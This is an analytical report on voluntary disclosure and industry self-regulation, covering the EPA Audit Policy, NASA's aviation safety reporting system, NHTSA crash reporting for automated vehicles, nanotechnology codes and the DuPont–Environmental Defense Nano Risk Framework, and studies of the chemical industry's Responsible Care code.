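The discussion so far has left out the risk a company takes when it hides a bad test result. Without that risk, testing would do the company no harm beyond the price of the test, since it could publish good results and bury bad ones. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) describes how companies worry about checking their own compliance with pollution laws. A disgruntled employee may report what a check finds, a court may order loyal employees to testify, and opponents in a lawsuit may obtain documents.

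US chemicals law also requires a company to report promptly to the EPA any information it obtains suggesting that a material may present a substantial risk. A duty to report bad results without a duty to look for them can discourage testing, because a company that never runs a study has nothing to report. This may be one reason, besides the expense, why so few companies volunteered for new tests in the American nanomaterials programme.

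The effect can also reinforce itself. When fewer companies test, having no data looks less suspicious, so a company loses less by not testing.

### When companies report their own violations

Since 1995 the EPA's Audit Policy has tried to make it less risky for companies to look for problems by reducing fines for those that find, disclose and correct their own violations of environmental law. A fine has one part that takes back what the company gained by breaking the rules and another that punishes it. Under the terms that Pfaff and Sanchirico describe, the EPA waives the punitive part entirely if the company found the violation through systematic audits, disclosed it within 21 days without prompting, corrected it within 60 days and took steps to prevent another. If the company found the violation another way, the EPA cuts that part by 75 percent. The policy excludes repeated violations and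 those that caused or may cause serious harm. According to the EPA, the 21-day limit still applies and companies now file online.

Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003. In 2005, about 1,500 of the roughly 1.1 million facilities regulated by the EPA did so. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) examined what distinguished the facilities that disclosed. Its working-paper version, *Turning Themselves In*, reports that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, or if an EPA initiative had singled them out for closer scrutiny. Larger facilities were also more likely to disclose. State laws granting immunity seemed to increase disclosure somewhat, but laws that kept audit documents out of court made no detectable difference.

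The EPA openly used the prospect of inspection to encourage disclosure. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, quote a letter in which the agency invited small steel mills to disclose violations before it and the states began inspecting more of them. An owner who expects an inspection soon has less to lose by reporting a violation now. But fear of inspection may not be the only reason firms report, because an inspection can also alert managers to rules they did not know they were breaking.

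The evidence on inspections is also mixed. *Corporate self policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that disclosed violations between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that regulators had caught, and found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. But regulators had probably inspected the caught companies more than most, so the comparison could have hidden an effect.

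Companies disclosed mostly minor violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations disclosed by companies with those the EPA found through its ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 percent of the disclosed violations but only 17 percent of the others. One telephone company, GTE, accounted for 600 of the disclosed violations, 511 of them for failing to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The fines the EPA would have charged before any reduction also suggest that the disclosed violations were less serious.

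Large cases weigh heavily in these figures, since 35 of the 137 contained about nine tenths of the violations. The policy also excludes the most harmful violations. Even so, the pattern resembles the one in the nanomaterials programme, where companies described uses and handling much more readily than toxicity.

Minor disclosures could still be useful if they identified companies that were policing themselves properly. Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008) tested this with data on accidental and other abnormal releases of toxic chemicals. On average, facilities that disclosed violations and committed to regular audits later had fewer such releases, and regulators inspected them less often. But both effects appeared only among facilities with clean records. The scheme seems to have helped companies that were already careful to improve, and the regulator could move some inspectors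 elsewhere.

Companies cannot be certain that a regulator will treat a disclosure as a sign of good faith. One former EPA lawyer told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to see disclosures as a "red flag". ACC Docket's *To Report or Not to Report* tells company lawyers that it may be better to fix a problem quietly if the agency has a history of giving little or no credit for voluntary reports.

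Short later studied hundreds of facilities under the Clean Air Act and found that compliance improved when regulators kept watch on companies that had promised to audit themselves, but worsened when regulators made overt threats, according to *Virtue or Else* in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Threats may lead firms to report more violations without improving their compliance.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

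American aviation handles the legal risk differently. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia as it approached Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding an air traffic clearance. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to pass the warning to other airlines.

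The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a programme for reporting such incidents in 1975. Pilots had reason to distrust it because the FAA could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore arranged for the reports to go to NASA, the space and aeronautics agency, which had technical expertise and no power to punish pilots. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976.

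Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA reports of unsafe events or conditions. Each reporter's name and contact details are on a separate strip. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. They then return the strip, stamped with the date, and remove names and other identifying details before the report enters a public database. If a hazard looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can correct it.

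The reporter also gets limited legal protection. The FAA may not use a report to NASA as evidence in an enforcement case, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and does not show that the reporter is unfit to hold a licence. The reporter must also have filed within ten days and had no violation on record in the previous five years.

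This makes a report a kind of insurance. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude may not know whether a controller noticed. Writing to NASA takes a few minutes, and the stamped strip will protect the pilot's licence if the FAA opens a case. By contrast, the EPA could prosecute the nanomaterial companies that reported to it, and had refused to promise them leniency.

NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, including about 100,000 a year recently. The system has been much less successful as a source of statistics. NASA warns users not to use the number of reports to measure how often something happens, because people choose whether to report and most of their accounts are unverified. If reports of a certain runway error double, pilots may be making it twice as often, or a newsletter may have reminded them to report it. Because names are removed, researchers also cannot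 go back to the reporter years later.

It is also unclear how much the system has improved safety. In 2004, nearly thirty years after the launch, GAO noted that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for evaluating the system's overall effectiveness (cited in Toffel and Short). Flying has become far safer since 1976, but changes in aircraft, training and air traffic control could also explain the improvement.

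The aviation reporting system may also be hard to adapt for companies. Most of its reporters are individuals describing their own mistakes or hazards they have seen, and they reveal no trade secrets. A chemical company that reports a toxic product may lose the product, and removing the company's name would help little if no other company makes it. Anonymity would also prevent the regulator from acting against that company. The aviation model is better suited to information a whole industry can learn from than to evidence against one product.

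### Self-driving cars, before and after a legal order

US regulators asked developers of self-driving cars for voluntary disclosure, then introduced compulsory reporting within four years. In September 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) invited developers to publish "voluntary safety self-assessments". Its guidance listed twelve topics, including the conditions in which a car could drive itself, what it would do if a system failed, cybersecurity and protection in a crash. A developer could cover all twelve by describing its methods, without giving crash figures. NHTSA did not approve the assessments, and a developer could test its cars on public roads without publishing one.

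In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber did not publish a safety assessment until November 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, investigated the crash and reported in November 2019. By then, 16 developers had published assessments, while more than 80 companies were testing self-driving vehicles. The board recommended that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory and evaluate them.

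In June 2021 NHTSA instead ordered 108 named companies to report crashes involving either self-driving systems or driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises. The order applied if the system had been in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Companies had to report the more serious crashes within a day of learning about them, and less serious crashes of self-driving cars every month. Those that failed to comply risked fines of more than $20,000 a day.

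NHTSA issued the order under its existing power to demand information from manufacturers, so it avoided the years of rule-making that the EPA went through for nanomaterials. The voluntary assessments had produced nothing comparable to what companies reported under the order. In roughly the first ten months, they reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them from Tesla, and 130 involving self-driving systems, 62 of them from Waymo.

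The figures do not show whose cars are safest, since companies did not have to report how far their cars had driven. Tesla's cars also send data to the company automatically, so it may learn of crashes that a manufacturer with less connected cars would miss. As with toxicity tests, a company that collects less information has less to report. Under the order, companies could also still cite trade secrecy in asking NHTSA to withhold parts of their reports from the public, including the description of the crash.

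A reporting order also gives the regulator a rule to enforce. In October 2023 a self-driving taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA. The following year it agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty, and in a separate criminal case it admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. If Cruise had left the same fact out of a voluntary self-assessment, it would not have broken any reporting rule.

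NHTSA imposed the reporting duty by order, so it can weaken the duty the same way. It has amended the order several times, and the changes that took effect in June 2025 relaxed it considerably. Companies now have five days rather than one to report serious crashes. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing, and they can leave out minor crashes of self-driving cars that cause less than $1,000 of property damage. These changes save companies work on trivial incidents, but they make later figures hard to compare with earlier ones.

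## Why did nanotechnology codes of conduct fade while one company's risk framework became an ISO document?

While governments waited for companies to respond to their voluntary data calls, other bodies wrote codes of conduct for nanotechnology. The codes were less demanding because a company could endorse one without handing over data. Even so, two of the three described below had become inactive by 2013.

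The risk framework that DuPont wrote with Environmental Defense (now the Environmental Defense Fund) lasted longer. In 2011 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a publisher of technical standards, issued its own version, which it still sells.

### Three codes of conduct

The European Commission's 2008 code for nanotechnology research was a recommendation to member states, with seven general principles. In October 2009 the Commission opened a public consultation on the code's effects and possible revisions. By the time it closed in January 2010, the Commission had received 49 valid answers from 17 countries, four of them outside the EU, according to Nanowerk's summary of Claire Auplat's 2013 survey. By mid-2011 the Commission had not updated the code.

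The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, developed the Responsible NanoCode in 2008 for businesses at every stage from the laboratory to the shop. It too had seven principles. The Society wanted companies to agree on what counted as good practice, so that indicators of compliance could be developed later. The code gave examples of expected behaviour but set no performance standards, and the Society did not plan for audits. Auplat found no documents later than a 2008 update, and the code's website had disappeared.

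BASF already had a general code of conduct when it added one for nanotechnology in 2007. A company that writes its own code can instruct its staff to follow it and does not have to recruit members, but outsiders usually have only the company's word that the staff comply. EPA's *Non-Confidential Submissions under the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* lists seven BASF reports to the American data call, about 260 pages in all. These reports are limited outside evidence that BASF took its code seriously, though it might have filed them without the code.

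### What the codes lacked

Auplat thought the voluntary codes had achieved little, and blamed their contents. They dealt more with management principles than with the technology's risks, set no performance standards, and included no way to judge whether a company had carried them out.

If a company promises only to "protect workers from harm", an auditor has nothing definite to check. The company could instead promise to measure airborne particles at its mixing stations every month and to stop work above a stated level, and the auditor could then ask for the measurements.

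However, if nobody could measure the codes' effectiveness, Auplat could not know that their impact was limited. It is safer to say that no one demonstrated an effect and that the European consultation attracted very little interest.

The lack of auditing does not explain why the codes faded, either. In *Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology*, Abbott, Marchant and Corley (2012) reviewed eleven voluntary schemes and found that none did significant monitoring or offered strong incentives to comply. The DuPont framework lasted even though it was one of these schemes.

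The European consultancy The Innovation Society and the certification company TÜV SÜD developed CENARIOS, a certification scheme for nanotechnology, in 2006. To get the label, a company had to assess the risks of its nanotechnology products, watch for new scientific and legal developments, and prepare for a crisis. TÜV SÜD then audited the company. The developers published their certification standard in 2008, and Abbott and colleagues could find no public developments after that. CENARIOS may still have had customers, but it did not become an industry reference despite its third-party certification.

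At the other extreme, a code that nobody enforced seems to have had some influence. The Foresight Institute, an American think tank, wrote guidelines to discourage people from building nanoscale machines that could copy themselves. Abbott and colleagues credit the guidelines with helping to create a strong ethical consensus against such machines, and cite as an example a design study for NASA whose authors took care to stay within them. Complying was easy, though, because nobody could build the machines anyway.

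### The six steps of the Nano Risk Framework

In June 2005 the heads of DuPont and Environmental Defense published a joint article in the Wall Street Journal called "Let's Get Nanotech Right". Their organisations began working together that September, released a draft framework for public comment in February 2007, and published the final version on 21 June 2007. Environmental Defense (2007) announced the release and described three products on which DuPont had tried the framework.

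One of these was Light Stabilizer 210, a titanium dioxide powder that protects plastics from sunlight. DuPont's published worksheet for it is 52 pages long. The six steps below follow the framework, using the powder as an example.

1. *Describe the material and its application.* The company records what the material is, what it is for and what is already known about similar materials. Light Stabilizer 210 only partly qualifies as a nanomaterial. About 10 to 20 percent of the powder is nanosized, according to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a Washington research programme.

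2. *Profile the life cycle.* The company gathers information on the material's properties, hazards and likely exposures, from the purchase of raw materials to recycling or disposal. Manufacturers can use the powder in films, packaging, construction and vehicles. A full profile therefore has to consider the workers who handle loose powder, the people who use the plastic, and what happens to the plastic once they throw it away.

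3. *Evaluate the risks.* The company works out where a hazard and an exposure coincide. If the powder could damage the lungs, for instance, it would be more dangerous on a factory floor than inside a sheet of plastic.

4. *Assess ways to manage the risks.* For a loose powder, these might include better ventilation, enclosed machinery or a different form of packaging.

5. *Decide, document and act.* The company goes ahead, changes the product or its handling, or stops, and writes down its reasons. DuPont went ahead and put Light Stabilizer 210 on the market.

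6. *Review and adapt.* The company returns to the decision when circumstances change. A new toxicity study would be one reason. Another would be a customer who wanted to spray the powder instead of mixing it into plastic.

The framework is stricter about missing information than the data calls were. A company has to acknowledge each gap, explain how it dealt with the gap, and justify its decision given what it doesn't know. That makes gaps harder to overlook, at least inside the company. But nobody outside checks the explanation, and the company doesn't have to share its worksheets.

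DuPont's two other trials covered carbon nanotubes and iron nanoparticles. It was using the nanotubes only in research on stronger plastics, so it drew up questions to answer before any product moved towards the market, and it tightened its internal procedures. It was considering the iron nanoparticles for cleaning polluted groundwater, but the review raised questions about their physical safety and where they would go once underground. DuPont decided not to pursue them until it had answers.

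The iron case matters most because DuPont turned the product down. But the account is DuPont's own, and the company was only evaluating the product, which is an easier test than giving up an established one.

### Why unions and campaign groups rejected it

On 12 April 2007, while the framework was still a draft, twenty organisations published *An Open Letter to the International Nanotechnology Community at Large* (2007) as the Civil Society-Labor Coalition. The signatories included the AFL-CIO (the largest federation of American trade unions), the United Steelworkers, Greenpeace and the Natural Resources Defense Council. They called the framework "fundamentally flawed" and urged everyone to reject it. They had declined to take part in the drafting because they expected others to use their participation, however sceptical, to make the framework look legitimate.

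In its letter, the Civil Society-Labor Coalition objected to who was writing the six steps, but didn't criticise any of the steps themselves. A company and a campaign group had drafted a text that they intended to offer to the EPA and other regulators, and the signatories thought this displaced public participation in policy. They also argued that industries had often used voluntary schemes to delay or weaken regulation.

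At the launch in June, DuPont's chief sustainability officer, Linda Fisher, replied to the second point without naming the coalition. She said the company did not see the framework "as a substitute for regulation" and hoped it would help governments draft suitable rules. On participation, Goode reports in *Framing the DuPont/ED Nano Risk Framework* that people from science, industry and government contributed, some by invitation and some by volunteering when the draft came out for review.

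Environmental Defense later kept pressing for compulsory reporting, which also counts against the charge of delay. The coalition was right to expect a long wait for a binding rule, but the EPA's delays seem a more likely cause than the framework, which the agency never adopted as policy.

Some critics thought the procedure too complex and onerous, and others thought it neglected small businesses and start-ups, as Andrew Maynard recalled in 2011 on the blog 2020 Science. Environmental Defense and DuPont said they had designed it for "small and large companies" and that it would fit into companies' existing safety procedures. The worksheet for one product ran to 52 pages, which suggests that the critics were at least partly right. A start-up with six employees might have to pay a laboratory for information that DuPont could produce itself.

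### How it reached ISO

National delegations do much of ISO's work, and a technical advisory group prepares the American position on nanotechnology. In 2008 members of this group other than DuPont and the Environmental Defense Fund proposed the framework as the basis for an ISO document and helped to adapt it. All 21 members voted in favour, according to *The Nano Risk Framework Gets Ready for Shanghai* (2008) by John Balbus, the Environmental Defense Fund's chief health scientist. The organisation planned to attend the next meeting, in Shanghai, to defend the framework's principles against changes by other countries.

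The timing was good because ISO's nanotechnology committee, set up in 2005, was moving beyond terminology and test methods into safety. In February 2008 its chairman listed support for legislation and "voluntary governance structures" among the purposes of its standards. The committee needed texts of this kind, and the American group already had a finished one.

According to the American National Standards Institute, an international working group led by Steven Brown of Intel prepared the document, and Chris Bell, also an American, was in charge of the project. ISO published it on 12 May 2011 as ISO/TR 13121, *Nanotechnologies — Nanomaterial risk evaluation*.

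Maynard, who had worked on ISO committees, compared the two texts and found that surprisingly little had changed. The ISO version kept the six steps, but the second was now called "material profiles", with the life cycle worked into the text. The writing was tighter, and the text was 66 pages long instead of 104. Brown said the ISO report suited small and medium-sized enterprises, which partly answered the old complaint. But the original was free, while ISO charged 158 Swiss francs for its version.

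TR stands for "technical report", a type of ISO document that gives information and guidance. A technical report has a lower status than a standard, although Abbott and colleagues call this one a standard. Balbus pointed out that countries and companies would not have to apply it in full. Even a full ISO standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

ISO began revising the 2011 report almost thirteen years after publishing it. The record for the new version, ISO's *Nanotechnologies — Nanomaterial risk evaluation* (2024), shows that the committee registered the project on 20 February 2024 and that it was still at the registration stage in August 2026. The new version is to be a technical specification, a type of document that can set requirements and is often a step towards a full standard. The 2011 text remains in force until ISO finishes the revision.

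### Why this text lasted

The framework was easy to adopt because it was already a procedure. The ISO working group could shorten it and rename a step without first having to decide what companies should do. Turning the seven principles of the Responsible NanoCode into a technical document would have meant writing most of that document from scratch. A code can also become a technical document if it is specific enough, as Britain's thirteen guidelines for internet-connected devices did within months.

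The framework was also free to read and copy. In 2008 its sponsors published translations in Mandarin, French and Spanish, according to the Environmental Defense Fund. CENARIOS was also a procedure, but companies had to go to TÜV SÜD for the label. Other organisations had less reason to promote a scheme that belonged to two businesses, which may help to explain why CENARIOS faded while the framework spread, even though only CENARIOS offered certification.

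Joint authorship probably helped as well. *Hazard and risk assessment strategies for nanoparticle exposures*, a scientific review, describes the two sponsors as organisations that would appear to have adversarial interests. Balbus wrote that several American industries supported the framework's approach and that people worried about health effects could support it too. Without Environmental Defense, the text would have been a chemical company's proposal for judging chemical companies. The group's involvement was enough for a committee of technical experts, but it did not win over the wider environmental movement. Environmental Defense had a department for corporate partnerships, and most of the twenty groups that signed the letter would not have accepted it as their representative.

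The three trials showed the committee that a company had followed the procedure and reached different decisions about different materials. None of the codes could offer such evidence. DuPont selected all three trials, so they don't show how well the framework would work for a reluctant company.

The report also had the advantage of being an ISO document. The Responsible NanoCode disappeared from view when its website went offline, whereas ISO has permanent staff and committees that carry on when individual members leave. A document stays in ISO's catalogue until ISO withdraws or replaces it, so the report could have survived for fifteen years with few readers.

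These explanations rest on a handful of schemes, and the framework had all the advantages at once, so there is no way to tell which advantages it needed.

### Did it become the industry's reference?

By March 2011, about 21,000 people had visited the framework online and it had been downloaded roughly 10,000 times, according to DuPont figures that Abbott and colleagues cite. Companies, trade associations, insurers and government agencies endorsed it or referred to it favourably. But Abbott and colleagues found little public information about whether anyone had put it into practice, or with what results.

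DuPont made the framework compulsory for its own nanotechnology work and gave the EPA a 35-page assessment of a polyester called Crystar 6920 PET, which was not one of the original trials. It also submitted the Light Stabilizer worksheet, so work done for the framework could serve as a response to the data call too. The EPA's list does not show that any other company did the same, although most of the other submissions have only a serial number as a title.

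The framework also had many competitors. In the year ISO published its report, the Danish Environmental Protection Agency (2011) reviewed the framework alongside five other tools for ranking or assessing nanomaterials, including a Swiss "precautionary matrix" and a guide from British Standards. The agency then set out its own tool, NanoRiskCat. Another review, *Needs and challenges for assessing the environmental impacts of engineered nanomaterials (ENMs)*, identified four tools, including DuPont's, as the best for helping a company decide whether to control its workers' exposure.

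Being one of the four best tools for a particular decision is a good result, but it doesn't mean the field has consolidated around that tool. The field may even have become more crowded. Surber (2025), in *Too Enabling to Fail*, a thesis on nanotechnology governance in Europe, argues that the growing number of voluntary tools has increased uncertainty. A small company that wants to behave responsibly first has to work out which tool to use.

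Auplat's survey judged that the initiative had gone no further after two workshops in 2008. That was wrong, since ISO had published its version of the framework two years before the survey appeared. The judgment may be more accurate about whether companies used the framework. Sales and downloads of the ISO report are weak evidence of use, because a company can buy the report and ignore it, or follow all six steps and never tell anyone. The best public evidence that the framework changed a decision is still DuPont's account of the iron particles, and DuPont might have shelved those anyway.

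## Does joining an industry code change what firms do?

For most voluntary schemes, the only evidence of what members do comes from the members, as with DuPont's account of its three trials. The American chemical industry is an exception. Since 1987, US plants that handle large amounts of listed toxic chemicals have had to report their releases to the EPA every year. In the years the accident studies cover, up to 2010, employers also had to tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, when an accident killed a worker or hospitalized three or more. Both duties applied whether or not a plant's owner had joined Responsible Care, the industry's code of conduct, so researchers can compare members with non-members.

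Most of their results are discouraging for the code's supporters, although one study of accidents found a large benefit.

### What members promised

Canadian chemical companies launched Responsible Care in 1985, soon after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), adopted the code in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. Vidovic and Khanna count it among the programmes in which the "stick" comes from a disaster rather than a regulator.

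The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Polls also showed that only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. A careful company could therefore suffer for a careless one's accident, and could do little about it alone.

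Every company in the association had to adopt the code. In the late 1990s the association had about 180 members, which made most of the industry's output. The code contained ten guiding principles and six sets of management practices, with more than 100 practices in all. These covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, dealings with suppliers and customers, and relations with neighbours, including emergency planning.

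The code specified actions for companies to take but not the results they should achieve. Its section on pollution called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting a level. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

Companies also assessed their own progress each year. Each company's chief executive signed the assessment and sent it to the association, and nobody outside the company had to verify it. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it never expelled any, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another. Instead, it relied on embarrassment by requiring executives to discuss their progress in front of their peers.

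Outsiders had little success in checking whether members followed the code. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 percent responded and 17 percent of those answered every question, which is about one in ten of the plants called. In 1996 the association introduced peer reviews, in which people from the industry examined a company's management systems, but the reviewers did not look for breaches of the law or measure emissions. When the campaigners repeated their calls in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

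### What falling emissions can show

The industry could nevertheless advertise that its toxic emissions, weighted by how harmful each chemical is, fell by nearly 50 percent between 1987 and 1996. The members' record looked even better. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, reports that average air pollution per employee, also weighted by toxicity, fell by 11.8 percent a year at members' plants between 1990 and 2000, against 2.6 percent a year at other plants. Over ten years, these rates amount to a cut of about 70 percent for members and less than 25 percent for everyone else.

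The figures are evidence that members' plants became cleaner, but they don't show that the code was responsible. Members started out dirtier than other companies of the same size in the same business, and King and Lenox found that dirtier companies tended to improve faster the following year. Some had had an accidental release that did not happen again, and others had not yet made the cheap improvements their competitors had already made. The Clean Air Act also forced plants that emitted many hazardous air pollutants to install better controls, whether or not their owners had joined the code. And a few very dirty plants can dominate an average, so it may fall sharply when one of them installs a scrubber, even if the rest do nothing.

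The EPA's 33/50 programme for toxic chemicals raised the same difficulty. Harrison dealt with it by subtraction, while economists used statistical models to compare participants with non-participants. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon concluded in 1999 that the programme had led to significant reductions. According to Innes and Sam (2008), Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna argued in 2007 that this effect disappeared once they allowed for time effects, which are changes that reach every plant in a given year, such as a new regulation or a cheaper substitute for a solvent.

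Suppose participants' releases fall from 100 tonnes to 80 after they join, while other companies' releases fall from 50 to 40. Both groups cut releases by 20 percent, so the programme has added nothing. Anyone who ignored the common trend would credit the programme with the participants' 20-tonne reduction.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran weighted the chemicals by their danger to health and found in 2006 that participants in several key industries had made no greater cuts than non-participants. But Innes and Sam judged the programme effective, as did Bi and Khanna in a later reassessment. Economists still disagreed about whether 33/50 had any effect long after the EPA declared its target met.

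### Did members improve faster than other companies?

King and Lenox made the first large comparison of companies inside and outside Responsible Care. They used the EPA's reports from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. The program had only 130 members in 1990 and 160 by 1996, but they were large companies and owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by toxicity, because a simple total of pounds emitted would have counted food colouring the same as poison gas. Each chemical's weight is one divided by the number of pounds a plant may spill before it has to notify the authorities. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so ten pounds of arsenic count as 10, while 5,000 pounds of the alcohol count as 1.

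They then predicted each plant's weighted emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry. The gap between actual and predicted emissions measured how dirty the plant was for its size and branch. They counted a company as improving if its average gap shrank from one year to the next.

In the simpler version of this analysis, members improved significantly more slowly than non-members. The other version compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, which removes any fixed differences between companies. Its estimate still pointed to slower improvement among members but was no longer statistically significant. Few companies had joined or left during the period, so this comparison was based on few cases.

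King and Lenox thought their results gave good reason to doubt that the code had sped up members' progress, but weaker reason to think it had slowed them down. Members might have reported their emissions more fully than other companies did, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

King and Lenox also found that the industry improved faster after 1990 than before, but only because non-members sped up, while members continued at their earlier pace. They suggest that the code may have drawn the attention of campaigners and customers to companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the code's benefit, because the non-members' progress counts against it. But new regulation could also have pushed non-members to improve faster.

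Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had a more basic objection, which concerned the data on plant size. The EPA's reports do not state how much a plant produced, so King and Lenox had partly reconstructed plants' sizes from a "production ratio" that companies supplied. Companies reported this ratio inconsistently, and a plant whose output had fallen by 20 percent might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger instead obtained yearly employee numbers, which are also an imperfect guide to output.

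### Membership for reasons unrelated to the plant

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also addressed self-selection more directly, using instrumental variables. This method relies on a factor that makes a plant more likely to be a member but has no other influence on its pollution. Any difference in pollution that goes along with that factor should then be an effect of membership.

The researchers used the fact that companies join Responsible Care with all their plants. In their example, local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the code then costs Dow less, because it already has to make some of the pollution cuts that members promise, so it is more likely to join. If it does, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. By comparing many plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants whose owners had less reason to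 join, the researchers could estimate the effect of membership.

The method fails if Dow applies what it learned in New Jersey to its Louisiana plant. The Louisiana plant would then become cleaner because of New Jersey's regulators, but the method would count the improvement as an effect of the code. In this example, at least, that would overstate what the code achieved.

About a quarter of the plants belonged to companies with no other plant, so the researchers needed different instruments for them. One was whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. Such a company had presumably joined for the lobbying and publicity, and the code later came with membership. This instrument is less convincing, because long-standing members may have differed from other companies in ways that also affected their pollution.

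In the version they published in 2013, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to similar non-member plants. Members' pollution could still have fallen, but by less than non-members' did. If a non-member plant cut its pollution from 100 to 80, a similar member plant would have ended at about 93. The difference equals roughly four years of cuts at the average plant's rate of 4 percent a year.

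The 15.9 percent figure is less certain than it looks. The researchers' earlier working paper, which covered 2,735 plants, measured pollution per employee and found no significant effect on average. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. The published version estimated a 15.1 percent increase in pollution intensity, which is outside that range. The size of this change shows that the result depends heavily on the choice of plants and methods. Neither version found that the code had reduced pollution.

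The working paper estimated a statistically significant reduction in pollution intensity from membership at only about 1 percent of member plants. Membership did less harm at plants that had polluted heavily the year before, perhaps because they had more to learn from other members.

### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same two researchers found a very different result for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), they studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 percent.

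This is surprising because member plants had more accidents than other plants. The researchers' presentation of *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* gives the figures behind the estimate.

| Plants | Accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Non-members, recorded | 1.12 |
| Members, recorded | 1.59 |
| Members, predicted by the model | 1.32 |
| The same members, predicted as if they had not joined | 4.31 |

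The reduction is the difference between the last two rows. It depends on the model's estimate that members' plants were so hazardous that, without the code, they would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members' plants.

To reach that conclusion, the researchers used the share of a company's toxic emissions that were hazardous air pollutants. The law required companies to reduce these pollutants anyway, so a company with a high share gave up less by joining. The share should have little direct effect on accidents, because burning off or absorbing a gas before it leaves the chimney does not stop a worker from falling or a tank from exploding.

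The size of the effect is doubtful for several reasons. Serious accidents are rare, and the sample contained only 304, so the estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than the usual 5 percent. The study found no significant effect on fatal accidents. For accidents that involved chemical processes or breaches of safety rules related to the code, the model predicted 6.70 accidents per 100 member plants without the code, more than the 4.31 it predicted for accidents of every kind. The second figure should include the first, so at least one of these predictions is badly wrong.

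The researchers also tried matching, which pairs members with non-members that resemble them in recorded characteristics such as size. This gave an estimated reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Given the members' recorded rate, that would mean the code had prevented nearly 30 percent of their accidents. The researchers still valued this reduction at $180 million a year. But matching cannot account for differences that nobody recorded, such as how seriously managers already took safety.

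Later data weaken the case further. *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2017) applied a similar model to the years 1995 to 2004. The estimate now pointed towards more accidents at member plants, though not significantly. Companies with a high share of hazardous air pollutants were also less likely to join in this sample, whereas Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had found them more likely to. Because that share is used as an instrument, its change of direction between samples makes it an unreliable basis for a large claim.

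In their 2014 paper, Li and colleagues suggested that the code had prevented accidents only in its early years, or that the rest of the industry had since caught up. They may be right, since memories of Bhopal were fresher in those early years. The original effect may also have been much smaller than 69 percent, or zero.

### Why a code might prevent accidents but not pollution

If the accident result is at least partly right, the difference between safety and pollution makes economic sense. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment, stops production and exposes the company to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Toxic emissions mostly harm people nearby, so the company may save nothing by reducing them, especially if no law limits the chemical.

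Preventing accidents and cutting pollution also differ in cost. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that managers can prevent many accidents by giving safety more attention, and that workers will cooperate because they are the ones who get hurt. Cutting pollution usually means buying equipment or redesigning the production process.

On this view, the code worked as a reminder. A chief executive who had to sign a yearly safety report and face other executives at regional meetings was more likely to ask whether the plants had carried out their safety audits. A reminder can be enough when a company already has good reason to act, but it is unlikely to persuade a company to spend millions on something that benefits only its neighbours.

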